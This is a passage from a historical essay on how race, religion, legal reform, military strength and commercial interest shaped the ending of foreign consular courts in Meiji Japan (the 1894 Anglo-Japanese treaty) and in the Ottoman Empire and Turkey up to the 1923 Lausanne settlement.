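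The vote shows that a non-Western state could become a great power without winning equal treatment for its people. It is weaker evidence about recognition between states, since nobody at Paris proposed to bring back consular courts in Japan or take away its Council seat. The Western powers were also divided. France and Italy, both colonial powers, supported the proposal, although they risked little by doing so because few Japanese people were moving to Europe.

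### Separating race from religion

Most of the states that Western governments excluded were neither white nor Christian, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more. The five cases below help because the two differences did not always occur together.

| Case | Main or official faith | Race as Western officials commonly saw it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti | Catholic | Black | Recognition by France in 1825, for a payment, and by the United States in 1862 |
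| Ethiopia | Orthodox Christian | Black | Independence recognized by Italy in 1896; foreign jurisdiction from 1908; League membership, with conditions, in 1923 |
| Ottoman Empire | Muslim | Unsettled, between European and Asian | Formal membership in 1856; foreign courts until the empire's end |
| Japan | Buddhist and Shinto | Asian | End of foreign courts in 1899; Council seat in 1919, but no racial equality clause |
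| Latin American republics | Catholic | White elites, mixed populations | Recognition by the United States from 1822; no general system of foreign courts |

Haiti and the Latin American republics shared a religion and had all recently broken away from European empires, so the difference in how the United States treated them points to race. But fear of slave revolts was so closely tied to race that we cannot fully separate the two.

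Religion seems to have mattered more for consular courts. Hope-Scott's advice to the British government in the 1840s distinguished Christian from non-Christian states, and Haiti is not among the sixteen places where Kayaoglu finds British extraterritorial jurisdiction. But Tonga is, and it had a Christian king when Britain obtained its rights there in 1879. Ethiopia was also Christian when it accepted French jurisdiction in 1908. Both cases came later than Haiti's, so they fit Gaffield's account of a shift from a Christian community to a white one. But they are only two cases, and both states were also much weaker than the powers they dealt with.

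Japan does not fit a simple ranking by race or by religion. It was neither white nor Christian, yet it abolished foreign courts well before Turkey did. Ethiopia, a Christian state, accepted foreign jurisdiction after Japan had ended it.

### Exceptions to the ranking

Japan's admission is the obvious objection to this argument, and Turkey's is another. If race and religion had set a firm limit, neither state could have ended its unequal treaties. Howland (2013), in *International Law, State Will, and the Standard of Civilization*, emphasizes the efforts of Japan's own leaders, who rebuilt the state over four decades to assert its sovereign equality. Japan became a world power and went on to victimize other countries.

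Defenders of the racial explanation can reply that the powers granted these exceptions one at a time and left the ranking in place. Oppenheim accepted Japan and Turkey as members but left the status of China, Siam and Ethiopia in doubt. Japan's extraterritorial claims in China and Korea gave it an interest in keeping lower-ranked states where they were. Anghie's idea that each arrival reveals a further gap would also explain the 1919 vote and the stigma that some states felt long after their admission.

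Ransford Miller's treatment of Siam at the State Department in 1909 counts against this reply. He held Siam to Japan's terms, applying one condition to several Asian states, and thought that a concession to one could help the others. He would have had less reason to fear a precedent if exceptions had been purely individual favours.

The reply needs a test of this kind because its defenders could otherwise cite refusals as proof of the ranking and dismiss every admission as an exception. Diplomatic records would seriously weaken it if they showed that Japan's success regularly shortened the wait for other states with similar courts and power. Evidence that Britain had demanded consular courts in white Christian countries with equally poor justice, and kept them for as long, would also count heavily against it. Brazil's special judge for British residents is the closest example so far, but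 that office ended in 1844.

Another test is whether states that met the published conditions were then treated equally, without facing new ones. The many Asian and African countries that joined the United Nations after 1945 were not rare exceptions, so the simple form of the reply does not apply to them. Anghie argues that the sovereignty they gained was nonetheless more vulnerable than Europe's. He cites Nauru, where Australia ran destructive phosphate mining before independence and the former administrators consistently denied responsibility for the damage. But such vulnerability would show that the ranking itself had survived only if international law treated these states worse than equally small and poor European ones.

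## Japan's 1894 treaty as a test of the explanations

On 16 July 1894 Lord Kimberley, the British foreign secretary, and Aoki Shūzō, the Japanese minister in London, signed a treaty that would close the British courts in Japan. Britain had more residents and more trade in Japan than any other Western country, and it had done the most to block earlier attempts to revise the treaties. Once Britain agreed, the other powers began to follow. The United States signed on 22 November, as GovInfo's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Empire of Japan* records.

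The treaty is a good test because it came before several supposed causes of Japan's recognition. Parts of Japan's new legal codes were not yet in force. Japan had not yet defeated China, and the two countries declared war only on 1 August. Its alliance with Britain was more than seven years away. Letters and telegrams from the negotiations survive in both Britain and Japan, so historians can compare the reasons officials gave with the order of events.

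### What each side gave up

Under the treaty, British jurisdiction in Japan would "absolutely and without notice cease and determine" on the day the treaty took effect, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty of Commerce and Navigation*. The foreign settlements in the treaty ports would become part of ordinary Japanese municipalities. In return, British subjects could travel, live and trade anywhere in Japan. They could also lease land and own houses and factories, and British ships could keep carrying cargo between most of the open ports.

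None of this could happen for at least five years, because Japan had to give a year's notice before the treaty took effect and could not give it until July 1898. A protocol replaced the old 5 per cent tariff with a list of duties on particular British goods, such as 5 per cent on rails, 8 per cent on cotton yarn and 10 per cent on cotton cloth. Japan could set its own rates on anything not listed, provided that it treated Britain no worse than other countries.

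The treaty took effect on 17 July 1899 and was to last twelve years. According to UK Parliament's *Treaty of Commerce and Navigation between Great Britain and Japan*, Japan gave notice on 17 July 1910 that it would end the treaty. This was the earliest date the treaty allowed, which suggests how much the remaining limits on its tariffs still mattered to Japan.

### The attempt to go round Britain

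Six years earlier, Japan had tried to weaken the Western powers' united position by starting with a country that had little at stake. The obstacle was the most-favoured-nation clause that Japan had first granted to the United States in 1854. JOI (2018), a publication of the Japan Institute for Overseas Investment, quotes the jurist Shinya Murase, who described the clause as "unilateral in obligation, unlimited in scope, and unconditional in operation".

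Mexico negotiated partly because its president, Porfirio Díaz, wanted more diplomatic partners as a counterweight to the United States, according to Uscanga (2024). Talks began in 1882, lapsed, and resumed in 1888. On 30 November that year, Mutsu Munemitsu, then Japan's minister in Washington, signed the treaty with his Mexican counterpart, Matías Romero. Mutsu was foreign minister when Japan reached its agreement with Britain in 1894.

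The Mexican treaty contained a different most-favoured-nation clause. According to the text of the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce* in "The World and Japan" Database, if either country granted a privilege to a third country without conditions, its treaty partner would receive it without conditions too. If the privilege came with conditions, the partner would have to meet the same or equivalent ones. If the other powers had accepted this principle, they would have had to give up their own courts, as Mexico had, to get the same access to the Japanese interior.

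Britain and France instead relied on their older, unconditional clauses, so the treaty did not change the policy of the powers that mattered. Sources also disagree about whether it was Japan's first "equal" treaty with a Western country. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Japan-Mexico Relations* says it was, but Losano, in *As relações diplomáticas entre o México e o Japão*, counts it as the second of the Meiji era, which began in 1868, after one with Peru in 1873. Neither treaty led Britain to close its courts, so any explanation of the 1894 treaty has to include something that changed British policy.

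### "Show us first your codes"

British officials took Japanese law seriously. Their consuls in East Asia had legal training because they ran courts there. Hymans recounts that Ernest Satow, a British diplomat with long experience of Japan, already thought in the early 1880s that the country was on course for full sovereignty. He took up a post in Siam in 1885 expecting to support treaty revision there too, but after studying the matter he decided that the Siamese were not ready to administer law in a way the West would accept. An 1889 Foreign Office note argued that raising Japan's status would not oblige Britain to raise China's, because China would be unwilling to change its laws.

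These judgments support the legal explanation because they distinguish Japan from other countries that Europeans regarded as Asian and non-Christian. They also show how demanding the legal test was. In a private letter of 1889, Satow wrote that Britain should "continue to say 'Show us first your codes'", as it had for twenty years.

In 1894 Britain stopped insisting on this. That March the Japanese acknowledged that their preparation of the codes was "in a backward state". The treaty still gave Britain no right to review the codes before its courts closed, and no way to withdraw if it found them inadequate. It also dropped the special guarantees for foreigners that Britain had demanded in earlier talks. Joan Röell, the Dutch prime minister, told a British diplomat in 1895 that he doubted the wisdom of such a "complete surrender".

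Kayaoglu, whose theory makes legal reform a necessary condition, can answer that Britain signed in 1894 but kept its courts in Japan until 1899, when the codes were ready. The best evidence for this is a note Aoki gave Kimberley on the day they signed, printed in The Hongkong Government Gazette as *Exchange of Notes* in February 1895. In it, Japan promised not to start the treaty's final year of notice until the parts of its codes "now in abeyance" were in force. The note also refers to codes Japan had already promulgated, so Hymans goes too far when he says Japan had not yet written them.

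But the note only required the codes to be in operation. It did not let Britain judge their quality or wait to see how Japanese judges applied them. Legal reform can explain why British officials considered Japan a candidate and why the courts stayed open for another five years, but not why Britain accepted a promise in 1894 after asking to see the codes first.

### Military strength and the fear of denunciation

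Hymans reports the historian Ian Nish's findings on whether Britain wanted Japan as an ally against Russia. Nish found that the Liberal government "had no thought of Japan as a possible ally", and he found no evidence that the Conservatives thought differently. British officials were not sure that Japan could withstand China. Francis Bertie, the Foreign Office official who negotiated the treaty, later argued for an alliance, but his biographer dates his interest in Japan as a rising power to its victory over China in 1895.

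The military records mostly support Nish. *Relationship with Distance*, Yu Suzuki's 2015 thesis on Britain, Japan and Korea, shows that British opinion was divided on who would win a war between China and Japan. Vice-Admiral Edmund Fremantle, who commanded the British squadron in East Asia, expected China to win. The intelligence divisions of the Admiralty and War Office rated the Japanese navy above China's northern fleet, but their report reached the Foreign Office on the day the treaty was signed, too late to affect the negotiations. Lord Rosebery, the prime minister, called Japan "a bulwark against Russia" on 30 July, two weeks after the treaty and after fighting had begun.

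Britain could still have thought Japan too strong to coerce, even if it did not want Japan as an ally. Bertie came close to saying so in a memorandum of January 1894. He warned that party politics might push any Japanese government into denouncing the old treaty, which would leave Britain with no trade advantages. He wrote that "we are not locally in a position to enforce our existing Treaty rights", and added that Japan's navy was nearly as strong as China's, its coastal defences were almost finished, and it had 70,000 well-armed troops.

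This is the episode's best evidence for the military explanation, and it weakens Hymans's claim that both sides knew Britain would win if the dispute escalated. Britain had the stronger navy overall, but Bertie was thinking about what it could do in East Asia and at what cost. Maurice de Bunsen, who had been running the British legation in Tokyo, also thought it better to negotiate than to drive the Japanese to do something rash, "curable only by gunboats".

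Fear did not make the British hurry or concede much. In January the Foreign Office concluded that Britain should move towards negotiation "in a leisurely manner". When Aoki later threatened to repudiate the old treaty, Kimberley told him that respect for treaties was one of the first principles of the states that Japan wanted to join. The historian Oishi Kazuo finds that from April onwards the British made no significant concessions and the Japanese had to give way on every disputed point.

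Hymans concludes from Britain's toughness that fear cannot have been its main motive. But Japan's draft of July 1893 had already proposed the unconditional abolition of British jurisdiction. Britain agreed to negotiate on that draft, so it may have been ready to make the largest concession before the hard bargaining over details began. Its firmness from April onwards is better evidence of the terms it wanted than of why it agreed to negotiate.

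Japanese domestic politics may also explain the timing. Yu Suzuki describes how the government of Itō Hirobumi arrested a mob that attacked a British chaplain, and on 31 December 1893 dissolved the lower house of the Diet, Japan's parliament, when it submitted a bill critical of treaty revision. Aoki had advised Tokyo that such firmness would win British confidence. On 12 January de Bunsen telegraphed that there was great advantage in negotiating with the present government, "which is strong and friendly", and Bertie agreed. On this account, Britain negotiated in 1894 because it had found a government that could keep an agreement and feared that the next one might not.

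### Race and rivalry

Racial and religious barriers cannot explain the treaty's date, because neither Japan's population nor its main religions had changed since Britain's earlier refusals. They may have affected where the treaty applied, since it excluded India, Canada, New Zealand, the Australian colonies and several other British possessions unless they chose to join within two years. Some Australian colonies objected to the treaty because they wanted to restrict Japanese immigration. Britain could therefore accept Japanese jurisdiction over British subjects in Japan without obliging the Australian colonies to admit Japanese settlers.

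The diplomatic form of the rivalry explanation does not fit the 1894 treaty much better. Kayaoglu notes that British files on extraterritoriality in Japan contain a lot of correspondence about how the other great powers would respond to Japan's demands. But Britain negotiated the treaty in secret, and it surprised and displeased France and Germany, which had both tried to win business in Japan by appearing more flexible than Britain about treaty revision.

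Nish also doubts that Britain expected a general commercial gain, since the treaty raised many tariffs immediately and would later let Japan raise them as much as it liked. The Foreign Office kept the negotiations from British merchants in East Asia, who were outraged when they learned the terms. The *Annual Register*, a yearly chronicle, reported that the foreign community considered the treaty "a shameful sacrifice of British interests". If Britain had a commercial motive, it was probably to help some other business.

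### Two battleships

Hymans argues that this business was shipbuilding. Britain had long dominated warship exports, but in 1881 France began to subsidize its shipbuilders, and in 1886 it lifted a ban on exporting guns. French banks also offered loans on good terms to governments that agreed to buy French ships. Figures that Hymans takes from the naval historian Theodore Ropp show how quickly the market changed.

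| Years | British warship exports (tons) | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879–1886 | Nearly 58,000 | 4,300 | 23,000 |
| 1887–1894 | Just under 50,000 | Nearly 54,000 | 12,000 |
| 1895–1902 | 218,000 | 47,400 | 42,000 |

Japan was part of this loss. In 1884 it ordered two cruisers from Armstrong's, an English gun maker and shipbuilder, but then it turned to France. In 1886 the French engineer Louis-Émile Bertin became chief adviser at the Yokosuka naval yard. Lord Salisbury, the Conservative prime minister, asked the British legation in July 1887 to help British firms compete. Francis Plunkett, the minister in Tokyo, replied that Japan had chosen the French model for its whole navy and needed little persuasion to buy French.

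The two governments had already linked contracts to treaty revision. In 1886 Plunkett complained to Itō that Japan was favouring Germany for a railway contract, and warned that this "must necessarily delay" revision. Itō answered that Britain had lost the contract because its diplomats had treated Japan harshly. Armstrong's did not win another Japanese warship order until 1891.

The sums became much larger in February 1893, when the Japanese navy obtained the money for its first two heavy battleships. Each would displace over 14,000 tons, more than three times as much as the navy's largest protected cruiser, and cost about £1 million. Together they were worth well over half of Britain's average annual exports to Japan in the early 1890s. In May William Kirkwood, a former British Crown Advocate in Yokohama, wrote to the politician George Curzon about a Japanese warship that had collided with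 a British steamer. He explained how galling it was for Japan to have to sue in a foreign court on its own territory, and feared that the resentment would send the battleship contracts to France.

Hymans then sets the naval orders beside the treaty talks:

- **December 1893 to January 1894:** Japan invited selected British firms to bid for the battleships. In January the Foreign Office decided to reopen the treaty negotiations.
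- **7 May:** Bertie raised further objections to the draft treaty. The same day Aoki telegraphed Mutsu to "strongly recommend Government to shorten completion of ironclads". His stated reason was the risk of strikes in British shipyards.
- **8–16 May:** The navy minister replied that Japan would buy one ship from Armstrong's and one from the Thames Iron Works. Mutsu confirmed this to Aoki on 16 May.
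- **Late May to early June:** Japan signed both contracts, and the treaty negotiations sped up.
- **16 July:** Britain and Japan signed the treaty.

Other governments made the exchange explicit in their dealings with Japan. In April 1896 France and Japan secretly agreed to trade warship orders for a new treaty. Japan ordered the cruiser *Azuma* and four torpedo boats from a French yard in June, and the two countries completed the treaty in August. Germany also held out for orders. It signed its treaty on 4 April 1896, and Japan then agreed to have the cruiser *Yakumo* built in Stettin. Neither country built another large ship for Japan.

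### How strong is the case for a bargain?

Hymans found no document proving that Britain made such a deal. Three days before the signing, Kimberley described the treaty's terms in some detail in a private letter to the chancellor, William Harcourt, but did not mention ships. Hymans answers that the Foreign Office considered chasing contracts improper, so officials would have avoided writing about it. In 1895 Satow, by then the British minister in Tokyo, told an agent for Armstrong's that he could not "tout" for the firm but would drop a hint.

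This taboo is only a partial answer, because some of Hymans's own evidence shows ministers writing about contracts in private. In November 1893 Rosebery, then foreign secretary, and his deputy Edward Grey privately told two British shipbuilders that China might order cruisers. That makes it more likely they wanted Japan's orders too, but it also makes their silence about a Japanese bargain harder to explain. Kirkwood's letter is weaker evidence than it looks, since Curzon was a Conservative and the Liberals were in office, and Hymans does not know what Curzon did with it.

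The timing also fits the battleship explanation less closely than the sequence suggests. Yu Suzuki cites a letter of 17 May in which Mutsu wrote that Aoki had reported major progress in the negotiations two days earlier. The talks were therefore progressing again the day before Mutsu confirmed the battleship order to Aoki, and about two weeks before Japan signed the first contract. Bertie might have heard of the order from Armstrong's, whose representative was in Japan, but nobody has shown that he did.

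Britain was also still willing to delay the treaty after both contracts were signed. When Aoki came to sign it on 14 July, the Foreign Office refused because of a report that Japan's minister in Seoul had asked Korea to dismiss its British naval adviser, Lieutenant Callwell. It agreed to sign only after Japan denied the report. If Japan agreed to the ship contracts in exchange for the treaty, Britain evidently did not feel bound to sign once the contracts were in place.

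The French and German deals make a British one more plausible, but Britain may have behaved differently. In February 1896 Satow told Itō that Britain disliked selling concessions to Japan to benefit its own shipbuilders. By Satow's account, Itō agreed that the British were unlike other people in this. Itō had been prime minister in 1894, so he would probably have known about an explicit bargain. But he may only have been polite, and both men could have said the same things if there had been an unspoken understanding.

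There is good evidence that British officials wanted the orders and that some knew resentment over the courts could lose Britain the sale, but it does not establish that this decided the date of the treaty. The fear that a later Japanese government would denounce the old treaty has better support, because Bertie recorded it as a reason to negotiate. Officials could also have acted on both motives together. In January 1894 the diplomat Cecil Spring-Rice advised flexibility to calm anti-foreign feeling in Japan, and immediately afterwards mentioned the navy's larger budget.

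### Norms first, interest second

Hymans uses the case to combine two explanations that scholars usually treat as rivals, the English School's emphasis on shared rules and Krasner's emphasis on interest. In his two-step model, norms determine which states are eligible for recognition, and interest determines when they receive it.

The rules for recognizing states could themselves begin as a way to serve a country's interests. In the 1820s, when the British foreign secretary George Canning was deciding which new Latin American states to recognize, he asked his diplomats whether each government had declared its independence for good, controlled and could defend its territory, had public support and had abolished the slave trade. These questions suited Britain at the time, but the Foreign Office kept using them routinely. Hymans argues that by the 1870s Japan clearly met the tests of independence,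 defence and stability, so the remaining question was whether it was "civilized", which officials judged mainly by its law.

The two-step model fits Japan well. Japan's reforms explain why British officials took its claim more seriously than China's or Siam's, and a change in British interests explains why they acted in 1894. The model does not depend on Hymans's most original claim, that the decisive interest was selling battleships, because it also holds if that interest was avoiding a denunciation.

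That flexibility is also a weakness, because a great power nearly always has some interest in a country it recognizes, and a historian who knows the date can look for an interest that changed shortly before it. To test the model, we would need states that met the rules but waited because nobody gained from recognizing them, and states that did not meet the rules and were refused despite having much to offer. Siam fits the second step better than the first, since it ceded land in 1907 and 1909 to regain part of its jurisdiction, long before its codes were complete. Hymans acknowledges that one case cannot support a general theory, and warns against extending the model past the First World War, when national self-determination changed the rules.

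Further archival work could settle the narrower question about the ships. Hymans found that the Foreign Office led on the treaty throughout and that neither the Cabinet nor Parliament debated it, so few people were involved in the decision. A minute from Rosebery, Kimberley or Bertie telling negotiators to hold back until Japan placed the battleship orders would prove his case, as would a telegram from Aoki reporting such a demand or a letter in a shipbuilder's files recording a minister's promise. The company papers may be the best place to look, because the French bargain of 1896 left no known trace in the Japanese archives. A record showing that Bertie resolved his objections in May without knowing about the orders would be strong evidence against Hymans's case.

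## The Ottoman Empire and Turkey, 1856–1923, as a second test

The Ottoman Empire had a long head start on Japan. The European powers formally admitted it to their public law in 1856, two years after Japan signed its first treaty with the United States. The Ottoman government had already issued a partial criminal code in 1840 and a partial commercial code in 1850, well before Japan's legal reforms began. Yet foreign courts remained in Turkey until 1923, 24 years after they closed in Japan. Any explanation that works for Japan should also account for this delay.

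### From favour to burden

Cassano (2022), in *The Capitular Regime in the Contemporary Age and Its Abolition*, traces the capitulations to trading freedoms that some Italian coastal cities had enjoyed under the Byzantine Empire. A strong state lost little by granting them. Slys, in *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire*, describes the early Ottoman grants as one-sided favours to foreign merchants, who could settle disputes among themselves by their own law, much as the empire's Christian and Jewish communities did. Each grant lapsed when the sultan died, and his successor could decline to renew the privileges of a country whose merchants had abused them.

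The French treaty of 1740 kept this tone. In its preface Sultan Mahmud I calls himself an emperor of emperors and a distributor of crowns, which is not how a ruler writes under duress. The treaty set out who would hear each kind of dispute:

- **Between French subjects:** French consuls decided under French law.
- **Between a French and an Ottoman subject:** Ottoman judges heard the case, but a French interpreter or consul had to be present.
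- **Between French subjects and other Europeans:** their ambassadors dealt with it, unless both sides preferred an Ottoman court.

Denmark and Prussia soon obtained similar terms. Many other states followed, including the United States, Brazil and Muslim-ruled Persia.

Towards the end of the eighteenth century, European governments began to argue that the capitulations were treaties between two parties, so no sultan could withdraw them without the other side's consent. The Ottomans lost their main protection against abuse as a result, even where the written privileges had barely changed. Foreign courts also took cases that the older rules had left to Ottoman judges. In *Rex v. Lawson*, a British judge in the empire claimed jurisdiction over an Englishman whose accuser was Turkish. The judge accepted that Turkish courts customarily heard such cases, but ruled that the custom had not cancelled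 Britain's treaty rights.

Foreign protection also spread to local people. Cobbing quotes a complaint that Greeks and Armenians "managed to get English passports under one pretence or another". In 1868 The Times repeated a story, probably invented, about a pasha who received the Austrian, French, Russian and English consuls one after another and realized that they were the same man in different uniforms.

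### Admitted in 1856, refused until 1914

Britain, France and Austria admitted the Ottoman Empire at the Paris peace conference largely because they wanted a barrier against Russia in the Mediterranean. Article VII of the treaty let it share in "the advantages of the Public Law and System (Concert) of Europe", and the powers promised not to interfere in its internal affairs. However, the treaty left all the foreign courts in the empire open.

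The Ottoman delegate, Ali Pasha, had asked for more. He said that the foreign courts created "a multiplicity of Governments within the Government" and made reform impossible. According to Slys, he complained that foreign judges favoured their compatriots and delayed their verdicts, which often went unenforced. He also said that Ottoman officials could not search foreigners' homes for evidence, that foreign witnesses refused to appear, and that some Ottoman subjects claimed another nationality to choose their court.

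The other delegates agreed there was a problem and promised a conference on it in Constantinople, which never took place. British politicians had long known about the contradiction. In 1829 Lord Aberdeen had said that Russia's privileges in the empire did not fit "the authority of a sovereign and independent prince", though he blamed Turkish justice for making them necessary. After 1856 Britain responded by improving its own courts, opening a supreme court with trained judges in Constantinople in 1857.

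The Ottomans asked again in 1862, 1867, 1871 and 1881. By 1867 they had also agreed to let foreigners own land, but they did not regain jurisdiction in return. The following year Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that consular jurisdiction was "in itself an evil". He still thought it a lesser evil than an untried court. He was willing to experiment with mixed courts in Egypt but not to extend them to the rest of the empire, which had "provinces in various stages of civilization".

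In 1881 the Ottoman foreign ministry sent a circular to the embassies. According to Slys, they all rejected it on the ground that the sultan could not cancel a treaty on his own. Unlike the usual objection about Ottoman law, this was one that better courts could not have met. With both objections available, a foreign government could refuse almost any Ottoman request.

An Ottoman court condemned the Belgian Charles Edouard Joris for the bombing of 1905, but the empire later released him, which shows how little it could do even after a direct attack on its ruler. Under the rules of 1740, Ottoman judges would have heard a case with Ottoman victims. Belgium alone could not have frightened the empire, so the Ottomans were probably more worried about the larger powers, which had the same privileges to defend.

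### The Young Turks change their argument

In 1908 the Young Turks, a group of reformist opposition movements, forced Sultan Abdülhamid II to restore the constitution he had suspended three decades earlier. Winrow follows their attempts over the next fifteen years to have the state accepted as a sovereign equal. They first claimed that the state was civilized, then relied on its military strength, and finally presented it as the expression of a people and a nation.

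At first the Ottoman government offered the constitution as proof of civilization. The grand vizier told the British ambassador that it had automatically ended the capitulations, along with two articles of the 1878 Treaty of Berlin that restricted Ottoman rule. The powers did make some concessions. They withdrew the foreign officers who supervised the police in Macedonia, and in 1909 they dissolved the commission that controlled the region's finances.

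But the foreign courts stayed, and within months of the revolution the empire lost more territory. Bulgaria declared independence, Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Crete announced its union with Greece. Winrow shows that the Young Turks' rivals could use the same argument against them. Emperor Franz Joseph said he was annexing Bosnia partly to give it a constitution. Georgios Streit, a Greek international lawyer, defended the union with Crete by citing Greece's higher civilization, which he linked to Christianity. The Ottomans had a good legal case over Bosnia, because Austria-Hungary had agreed in 1879 that its occupation would not affect the sultan's sovereignty, but no other power would enforce that promise.

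The reformers also disagreed about what a civilized constitution required. The Committee of Union and Progress (CUP), the strongest Young Turk organization, wanted a centralized state, while Prince Sabahaddin wanted a decentralized one. In April 1909, supporters of a brief counter-revolution demanded constitutional government under Islamic law. None of these plans dealt directly with the complaint that the empire lacked one reliable set of courts. The failure of 1908 is therefore stronger evidence against a general test of civilization than against Kayaoglu's narrower theory about law.

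Italy's invasion of Libya in 1911 and the Ottoman defeat in the Balkan Wars of 1912–13 discredited the appeal to civilization. The CUP seized power in 1913 and looked for allies. Writers close to it, such as the sociologist Ziya Gökalp, increasingly treated civilization as a way to strengthen the state rather than as a standard by which Europeans would judge it.

On 9 September 1914, a few weeks into the First World War, the Ottoman government announced that it would abolish extraterritoriality from 1 October. Slys recounts that it had already tried to win the Allies' consent by offering them neutrality or support. The announcement alarmed foreign residents. The American ambassador, Henry Morgenthau, wrote that the thought of Turkish prisons "made their flesh creep". Kayaoglu notes that Germany and Austria also rejected the abolition, although the empire was about to join their side.

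Historians disagree about how much the foreign courts influenced the Ottomans' decision to enter the war. Winrow reports Kayaoglu's view that the Ottomans joined mainly to end extraterritoriality, but Winrow gives more weight to their fear of Russia and of a plan for internationally supervised reforms in the Armenian provinces. The alliance led Germany to give up its privileges in 1917, and Austria soon followed. The Soviet government renounced Russia's in 1921.

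Defeat in 1918 put these gains in doubt. The Treaty of Sèvres, which the sultan's government signed in August 1920, would have restored the capitulations for the Allies, assigned territory to Greece and Armenia, and provided for a Kurdish state. Mustafa Kemal's National Movement in Ankara rejected the treaty. Its assembly claimed to represent the people and used the language of self-determination that Woodrow Wilson and Lenin had made popular. The nation it spoke for was largely Muslim, partly because the wartime government had deported and massacred Armenians and other Christians.

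Winrow's account explains why the Turkish leaders kept changing their argument, but a good argument was not enough to secure a state. Armenians and Kurds also appealed to self-determination, and the Treaty of Sèvres had met some of their demands. Britain decided before the Lausanne conference not to pursue a Kurdish state. By then the Ankara government had beaten the Greek army and controlled most of the disputed land.

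### The settlement at Lausanne

The Lausanne conference opened on 20 November 1922. *Treaty of Lausanne* (2018), an introduction to the treaty's text, lists Japan among the eight states that took part. Japan had closed the foreign courts on its own territory twenty-three years earlier, and it attended as one of the Allied powers that negotiated the end of foreign courts in Turkey.

The Allies accepted that the capitulations might end but wanted guarantees in their place. The commission on foreigners, under the Italian Marquis Garroni, asked Turkey to employ foreign judges, who might hear cases involving foreigners, and to let foreign experts take part in its legal reforms. British residents of Constantinople had similarly suggested that the powers could abolish the capitulations in name, to satisfy Turkish pride, and keep the essential guarantees in another form.

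Ismet Pasha, the chief Turkish delegate, understood the purpose of these proposals and refused them. *Defective Justice System*, a press cable sent from Lausanne on 28 December, reports him as saying that Turkey's judicial system was equal to any in the world. He called a proposed international court worse than the old capitulations. Lord Curzon, the British foreign secretary, called the speech the most uncompromising of the conference so far. In February 1923 Ismet left, and the talks collapsed and did not resume for more than two months.

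The compromise that followed was much closer to the Turkish position. Turkey agreed to employ legal advisers from neutral countries for a limited number of years. The Permanent Court of International Justice would propose the names, and the advisers would have no power to judge cases. In May Ismet offered to notify them immediately whenever the authorities arrested or prosecuted a foreigner. Britain was still opposed, according to the Timaru Herald's *Judicial Regime* (1923). The final settlement, published in *Treaty of Peace with Turkey, and Other Instruments* (1923), included a weaker version that required officials in the judicial districts of Constantinople and Smyrna to notify an adviser immediately after an arrest or search. Foreigners could also take marriage and divorce cases to their own national courts.

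On 24 July 1923 the parties signed the treaty, and in Article 28 the Allies accepted "the complete abolition of the Capitulations in Turkey in every respect". The advisers seem to have had little influence. Winrow cites Kayaoglu's finding, based on Ismet's memoirs, that they played no significant part in reforming Turkish law.

### The concession came before the codes

The table sets the main decisions beside the state of Ottoman and Turkish law and the country's strength at the time.

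| Date | Law | Military and diplomatic position | Outcome for the foreign courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1856 | Partial criminal and commercial codes | On the winning side, but dependent on allies | Kept |
| 1881 | Land code, an appeal court | Recently defeated by Russia | Kept |
| 1908–1909 | Constitution restored | Losing territory | Kept |
| 1914 | No major change | Neutral, with both sides seeking its favour | Abolished by the Ottomans; all the powers object |
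| 1917 | No new general codes | At war beside Germany and Austria | Given up by Germany, then Austria |
| 1920 | No new general codes | Defeated and partly occupied | Restored for the Allies under Sèvres |
| 1923 | New codes promised | Victorious over Greece | Given up by the Allies |

Supporters of the legal explanation can account for the early refusals, because Ottoman reformers had added new courts without closing the old ones. Slys, following Kayaoglu, counts Islamic courts, communal courts for religious minorities, consular courts, mixed courts and secular state courts, several of which might claim jurisdiction over the same dispute. Edmund Hornby, a British judge who worked in Constantinople, complained that "nobody knows the law, which is about to be applied". He was hardly impartial, but foreign merchants would have had trouble predicting which rules applied to them. The empire had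 more legal codes than Japan in the 1870s but still fell short of Kayaoglu's ideal of one uniform system.

This defence fails for 1923, because the Allies gave way before the courts were uniform and before they had seen the new system work. Ismet told the conference that Turkey had "completely secularized" its judicial institutions, but the religious and communal courts did not close until 1924. Turkey adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's in 1926, along with new penal and commercial codes, and a code of civil procedure in 1927. Garroni said during the talks that Turkish justice had "not yet been able to give proof of its worth".

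Slys nevertheless thinks that Turkey's apparent progress in law, together with its promise of further reform, was most likely the deciding factor. Its government may well have looked more committed to secular law than the sultans had. But the Ottomans had been promising reform since 1839, and by Ismet's own account many of their European-style codes were decades old. We still need to know why the powers would have accepted this promise when they had not accepted earlier ones.

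Britain had also signed its treaty with Japan before the Japanese codes were complete, but British courts stayed open there for another five years, and Japan promised to bring the remaining codes into force before those courts closed. Turkey made no such promise. Kayaoglu claims that a state must institutionalize its law before foreign courts leave. Japan just about fits that claim, but Turkey fits only a weaker version, such as one that requires a credible plan for reform.

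### Strength, rivalry and religion

The military explanation fits the last decision best. Turkish law changed little in the three years between Sèvres and Lausanne, but the balance of force changed a great deal. Turkey defeated Greece, which Britain had supported, and the Allies had sent most of their soldiers home. Slys reports the view that the Allies did not think foreign courts were worth another war. That view also makes sense of Ismet's walkout, which would have been much riskier for a government without an army.

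The Ottomans were on the winning side in the Crimean War but could not close the foreign consular courts on their territory in 1856, apparently because they relied on Britain and France, which ran some of those courts. Turkey seems to have had more leverage in 1923 because it could reject the Allies' terms and still control Anatolia. That leverage still depended on where its troops were. Turkey also wanted the province of Mosul, but Britain held it as part of Iraq and refused to hand it over at Lausanne.

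Rivalry among the powers explains the empire's formal membership better than it explains the end of the foreign courts there. Britain and France needed the Ottomans against Russia, so they offered them a place in the European system. They could protect the empire this way without trusting its judges or taking anything away from their own citizens. When the powers wanted Ottoman territory for themselves or their clients, as in 1908, membership gave the empire little protection.

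Neither alliance would openly accept the Ottoman abolition of the capitulations in 1914, although both were competing for the neutral empire's favour, which should have put it in an excellent position to bargain. Germany accepted the abolition only after more than two years of fighting alongside the Ottomans, which suggests that dependence on an ally during a long war counted for more than competition for its support beforehand. Winrow argues that the Ankara government had exploited divisions among the Allies before the Lausanne conference. These divisions probably made it harder for the Allies to threaten force, but they still negotiated over the courts together at Lausanne.

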